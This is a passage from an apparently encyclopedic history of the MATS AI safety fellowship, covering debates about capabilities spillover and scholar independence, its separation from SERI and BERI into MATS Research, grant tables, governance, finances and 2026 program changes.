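Kidd had two answers to the worry about capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more able. He said that most scholars were already graduate students in technical subjects and would probably have worked on AI anyway. He also said that MATS recruited mainly through AI safety groups, paid much less than an industry internship, and asked applicants difficult questions about alignment. But in the comments on his post, he said that the program had since advertised on Twitter, YouTube and TikTok, and that the team had expected somewhat weaker applicants as a result.

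He also thought that one additional typical scholar working on safety would offset the harm from five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. On that estimate, a cohort that sent five people into capabilities would lose the value of half to one safety researcher, which is very little for a cohort of 58.

The argument's weak point is its focus on the typical scholar, because MATS's organizers believe that most of their impact comes from a few exceptional ones. If so, most of the harm could also come from a few exceptional people, and one brilliant capabilities researcher might cancel out many ordinary successes. Safety research can also make AI more useful, an effect that counting jobs does not measure.

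The survey gives Kidd some support. Only one of the 72 respondents, or 1.4%, worked on capabilities. MATS first published a figure of 7%, then corrected it because two of the five people it had counted were outside the survey period and two others had replied late. Including the late replies gives three of 74, or 4.1%. The survey counts safety work at companies that build advanced AI as alignment work, so a critic who thinks such jobs help those companies compete would consider even the higher figure too low.

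There is also some evidence that MATS drew people away from other technical work. When MATS asked the summer 2023 scholars what they might have done otherwise, 41% chose working at a technology company as one of their answers. One said they would have been supporting capabilities research.

### Did scholars think for themselves?

Kidd's advice to scholars about their mentors' views was "download but don't defer." He pointed out that scholars spent far more time with one another than with mentors, and that staff mixed people from different streams in housing and discussion groups. Several scholars had changed mentors when their interests diverged. A month into the Berkeley phase, scholars had to write a plan explaining which danger from AI their research addressed and how it would help.

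Alumni valued their peers at least as highly as their mentors. In the 2024 survey, 82% called peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. But one respondent said the greatest benefit was quickly absorbing how experienced researchers saw the world, which could reflect either good teaching or the deference that critics feared.

The research plans are more direct evidence. MATS gave the summer 2023 scholars' plans an average grade of 74 out of 100. Scholars tended to lose the most points on the danger they were addressing and how their work would reduce it, and did better at planning the research itself. Some neglected the plan because they didn't need it to get an extension, so the grades probably understate what they knew.

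By 2025 the debate was about whether scholars understood the danger at all. One critic claimed that half of them finished a program unable to explain why AI might threaten human survival. A former scholar who had attended in 2023 and 2025 had met people who seemed never to have thought about it, but believed that most were very concerned. Kidd rejected the critic's estimate. He agreed that scholars spent more time on experiments and less on strategy than three years earlier, and thought this was a good thing. Reading groups on strategy had attracted little interest.

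Kidd also noted that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025. The lower rate shows that the program had become more popular, but it doesn't measure what its scholars understood. As the critic replied, a program that leads to well-paid jobs will also attract more people who mainly want those jobs.

This criticism probably applies less to the winter of 2022–23. Alignment was then a small, obscure field, the organizers looked for applicants who already knew its main ideas, and a third of the mentors worked on the basic theory of agents and their goals. One participant in the 2025 discussion guessed that early scholars were slightly weaker on average but more varied, and so included more of the exceptional people who matter most.

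## From SERI MATS to an independent organization, 2023 to 2026

By early 2023, SERI MATS trained its scholars in Berkeley and London and employed staff through BERI. Its connection with Stanford was mostly its name, which the organizers probably dropped between June and October 2023. They also set up a nonprofit company, MATS Research Inc., in 2023, but it had no money until January 2024. Open Philanthropy first recommended a grant directly to the company in June 2024.

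### Dropping the Stanford name

*SERI MATS—Summer 2023 Cohort* (2023), the organizers' April call for summer applications, presented the program as a joint initiative of SERI and BERI, with support from Conjecture and AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy still referred to SERI's program in its June grants for that summer. By 20 October, when applications opened for the following winter, the organizers were calling it "MATS (previously SERI MATS)".

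They gave no reason for the change in the winter call, or on the page where MATS records the end of BERI's sponsorship.

The program had Stanford in its name, but its link with the university was already loose, and its scholars did not have the standing of university visitors. An exchange under the summer call shows this. At a visa interview, officials had asked an applicant from abroad for the papers for a J-1, a visa that American universities often arrange for visiting researchers. The organizers replied that MATS could not offer J-1 visas because it was an educational seminar and independent research program, so scholars had to come as business visitors or on a visa waiver.

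### The summer 2023 cohort

The cohort during the name change had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, ten of whom were returning from the winter cohort. MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants (15%) for online training. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from zero to 31%, and one mentor found nobody who met their standards. Fifty scholars then did their research in person and ten remotely.

The organizers had told applicants that scholars would move from training to research "by default". A commenter had heard that in earlier rounds many people learned only near the end of training that they could not continue, when it was too late to make other summer plans. Two mentors did cut the number of scholars they kept at that point. One was probably Neel Nanda, since the organizers later reported that 19 people finished his previous training phase and nine went on to research. For most other scholars, the risk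 that a reader had pointed out in 2022 was now small.

About a third of the final projects tested what AI models could do or demonstrated a danger, and a fifth were in mechanistic interpretability. Mentors rated how enthusiastic they were about each scholar continuing, and gave 94% of scholars at least 7 out of 10. But a summer was usually too short to publish a paper, and 75% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment.

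The training was less uniform than the call suggested. MATS offered four group discussions based on an alignment course, but about a quarter of scholars attended none and only about 15% attended all four. Some mentors had told scholars to give the course low priority and assigned their own reading instead. This gives some support to critics' worry that scholars would learn mainly their own mentor's view of the field.

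### Where the grants went

Open Philanthropy's grants show how the arrangements changed. Open Philanthropy described its grant to BERI for the summer 2023 cohort as support for BERI's collaboration with SERI. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* (2023) dates that grant to June. Open Philanthropy gave a larger grant to AI Safety Support, again naming SERI as the partner.

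In November, Open Philanthropy no longer mentioned SERI in its descriptions. It described BERI as collaborating with AI Safety Support, and named BERI as the partner in its grant to AI Safety Support.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Partner named |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | BERI | $428,942 | SERI |
| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | SERI |
| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | AI Safety Support |
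| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | BERI |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | None |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | None |

None of the summer 2023 money in the table went to Stanford, so dropping SERI from the descriptions did not remove a recipient. The June 2023 grants total about $1.67 million, less than half the $3.59 million in Open Philanthropy's main grants for the previous winter. This fits the organizers' account that funding limited the number of places that summer.

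The grants of May and June 2024 supported the sixth and seventh programs, which ran in summer 2024 and winter 2024–25. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records the first grants to the new company, MATS Research. The company received 59% of the money for both programs, and AI Safety Support received the rest, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). In October 2024, AI Safety Support received another $709,567 for an extension, according to Longterm Wiki.

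AI Safety Support paid the scholars' stipends. In winter 2023–24 it gave most of them $12,000 for training and research, compared with the $22,000 the organizers had offered in 2022. The training was also shorter, but the organizers said at the time that they were short of money. The new company reported no grants to individuals in 2024, so AI Safety Support most likely kept paying the stipends after MATS separated from BERI.

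### Setting up the company

MATS lists three documents that record the legal steps. The articles of incorporation created the company. Organizations use Form 1023 to ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, to recognize them as charities. The determination letter is the IRS's approval, which makes donations tax-deductible.

MATS also lists a 990-N for 2023, a short notice that very small charities file instead of a full tax return. The first full return covers 2024. A copy on Siviq, a website that publishes nonprofits' tax data, gives 2023 as the year of formation and shows no assets at the start of 2024. The company therefore existed during BERI's sponsorship, which MATS dates to "prior to 2024", but BERI still handled the money.

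BERI then began transferring money to MATS Research. It sent $1,000 on 29 January 2024, perhaps to test the bank details, and $499,000 four days later. Two payments of $500,000 followed on 10 May and 3 June, bringing the total to $1.5 million. BERI had most likely been holding this money for the program. On 11 June MATS Research received $3 million from Open Philanthropy, the first part of its June grant. BERI sent another $450,000 in March 2025, more than a year after the sponsorship ended, possibly because the two organizations were still settling their accounts.

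The change confused at least one donor, who asked around early 2024 whether MATS was a registered charity. He posted the question on MATS's fundraising page at Manifund, a charity that raises money for projects online. Austin Chen of Manifund wasn't sure, but the donor eventually worked out that he could give to BERI and mention MATS.

### Staff, board and money

BERI had become a large employer mainly by housing other people's projects. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, shows 30 employees on BERI's 2023 tax return, while *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions* (2024) lists two full-time core staff. The Cause IQ summary lists Christian Smith as director of the MATS program, with pay of $137,700, slightly more than BERI's own Sawyer Bernath earned. If BERI counted all of its 2023 grants from Open Philanthropy for MATS as income that year, those grants made up 42% of its revenue.

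In 2024 the new company reported 27 employees, counting everyone on the payroll during the year. MATS's fundraising page had listed eight full-time staff. Kidd and Smith were co-executive directors, earning $123,879 and $112,551. Smith may have earned less because BERI still employed him for the first weeks of the year, or because he took a pay cut.

MATS Research also had its own board, with Joshua Jacobson as president, Michael Aird as secretary and Abigail Olvera as treasurer. The company classed all three as independent. They were unpaid and each worked about an hour a week, while Kidd and Smith worked full time and had no vote on the board. According to the 2024 return, nobody outside the board could appoint its members or had to approve its decisions. This is the clearest evidence of formal independence, because it means that Stanford, BERI and funders had no veto.

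MATS board members with a conflict of interest must disclose it and leave the room while the others decide what to do. The board or a committee must also approve pay before MATS first pays it. But MATS did not give every board member a copy of the 2024 tax return before filing it, and a co-executive director approved the final version. An independent accountant audited MATS's accounts.

Those accounts agree closely with what MATS publishes. The cash gifts on its transparency page for 2024 total $6,248,394, and revenue on the tax return was $6,308,393. The difference of $59,999 is within a dollar of the $60,000 still owed to the company at the end of the year.

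The company spent $2.9 million in 2024 and finished the year with $3.4 million in net assets, 87% of which donors had restricted to particular uses. The remaining $438,643 would have covered about eight weeks of spending at that year's rate.

A reserve matters more to an independent organization. As the employer and holder of the money, BERI would probably have had to deal with a wage dispute or an unpaid bill, but MATS Research now has to deal with such problems itself. It no longer depends on another charity's paperwork, though. In March 2025, Cause IQ listed BERI's California charity registration as delinquent and warned that BERI may not operate or ask for donations there, which could have interrupted fundraising for a project still under its sponsorship. Late filings or unpaid fees commonly cause delinquency, and this listing came too late to explain the separation.

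### Raising money from more people

MATS began looking for smaller donors before it received its first direct grant from Open Philanthropy. Kidd reported on Manifund that donations had paid for 8.5 additional scholars in winter 2023–24, at $22,400 each. The same page lists the cost of a scholar as about $35,000, excluding staff time. An additional scholar may cost less because the program has already paid for some of what they use, but the two figures may also cover different lengths of stay.

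By then 1,220 people had applied for summer 2024, and Kidd expected to accept 3% to 5%. Nanda made only a token donation because he thought MATS was too large for his gift to make much difference. In 2025 MATS received $20.9 million in cash gifts, 96% of it from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) or Good Ventures, the foundation that Coefficient Giving advises. In 2024 Open Philanthropy provided about 65%, and another 24% came through BERI, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

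MATS became legally independent, but it still depended on its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, at least as much as before. Coefficient Giving cannot appoint the board, but if it stopped giving, MATS would have to shrink drastically or find a replacement of similar size.

AI companies have given much less, by letting MATS use their products for free. MATS values Anthropic's contribution in late 2024 at $35,000, Google's in November 2025 at $100,000 and OpenAI's in March 2026 at $120,000. These gifts create a possible conflict of interest because the program's participants study the same companies' models, but losing the gifts would not threaten the program's survival.

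### What the letters stand for

Until 2023 the program was called "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", after the theoretical work of the Stanford trial. By November 2023, Open Philanthropy was calling it "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars". The new name was more accurate because it described theory as one part of the program, which also included a lot of experimental work. The organizers were still using it in *Apply to MATS 8.0* (2025), their call for applications for summer 2025.

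On Manifund, MATS instead stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security", which leaves out both "theory" and "scholars". The participants' title also changed, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* calls them fellows. The company's legal name, MATS Research Inc., does not spell out the acronym.

The program's subjects changed along with its name. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy described MATS as offering mentorship in AI alignment. Its November description added interpretability and governance, and the company's 2024 tax return also mentions security.

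### MATS in late 2026

MATS has moved from two cohorts a year to three. Its first autumn cohort was due to run for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) introduced separate tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organizations or help the field grow. Earlier scholars, such as Marius Hobbhahn and Jessica Rumbelow, had founded organizations after leaving the program, and the second track makes this a deliberate aim.

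Autumn fellows received $5,000 a month, about the same rate as in winter 2023–24, plus $8,000 a month for computing. For winter 2027, MATS has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month, lengthened the program to 12 weeks and offered technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing. The optional extension has grown from four months in 2023 to between six and 12 months in the call for summer 2025.

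MATS now has a British company, MATS Research UK Ltd. The American company, MATS Research Inc., had an office and two employees in Europe in 2024 but reported no related organizations, so it probably set up the British company later. The British company has no shareholders. MATS Research Inc. is its only member, so MATS can run its London program through a local company while the American board keeps control. MATS Research Inc. is also the guarantor, which normally means it promises only a small fixed sum toward the British company's debts if that company closes.
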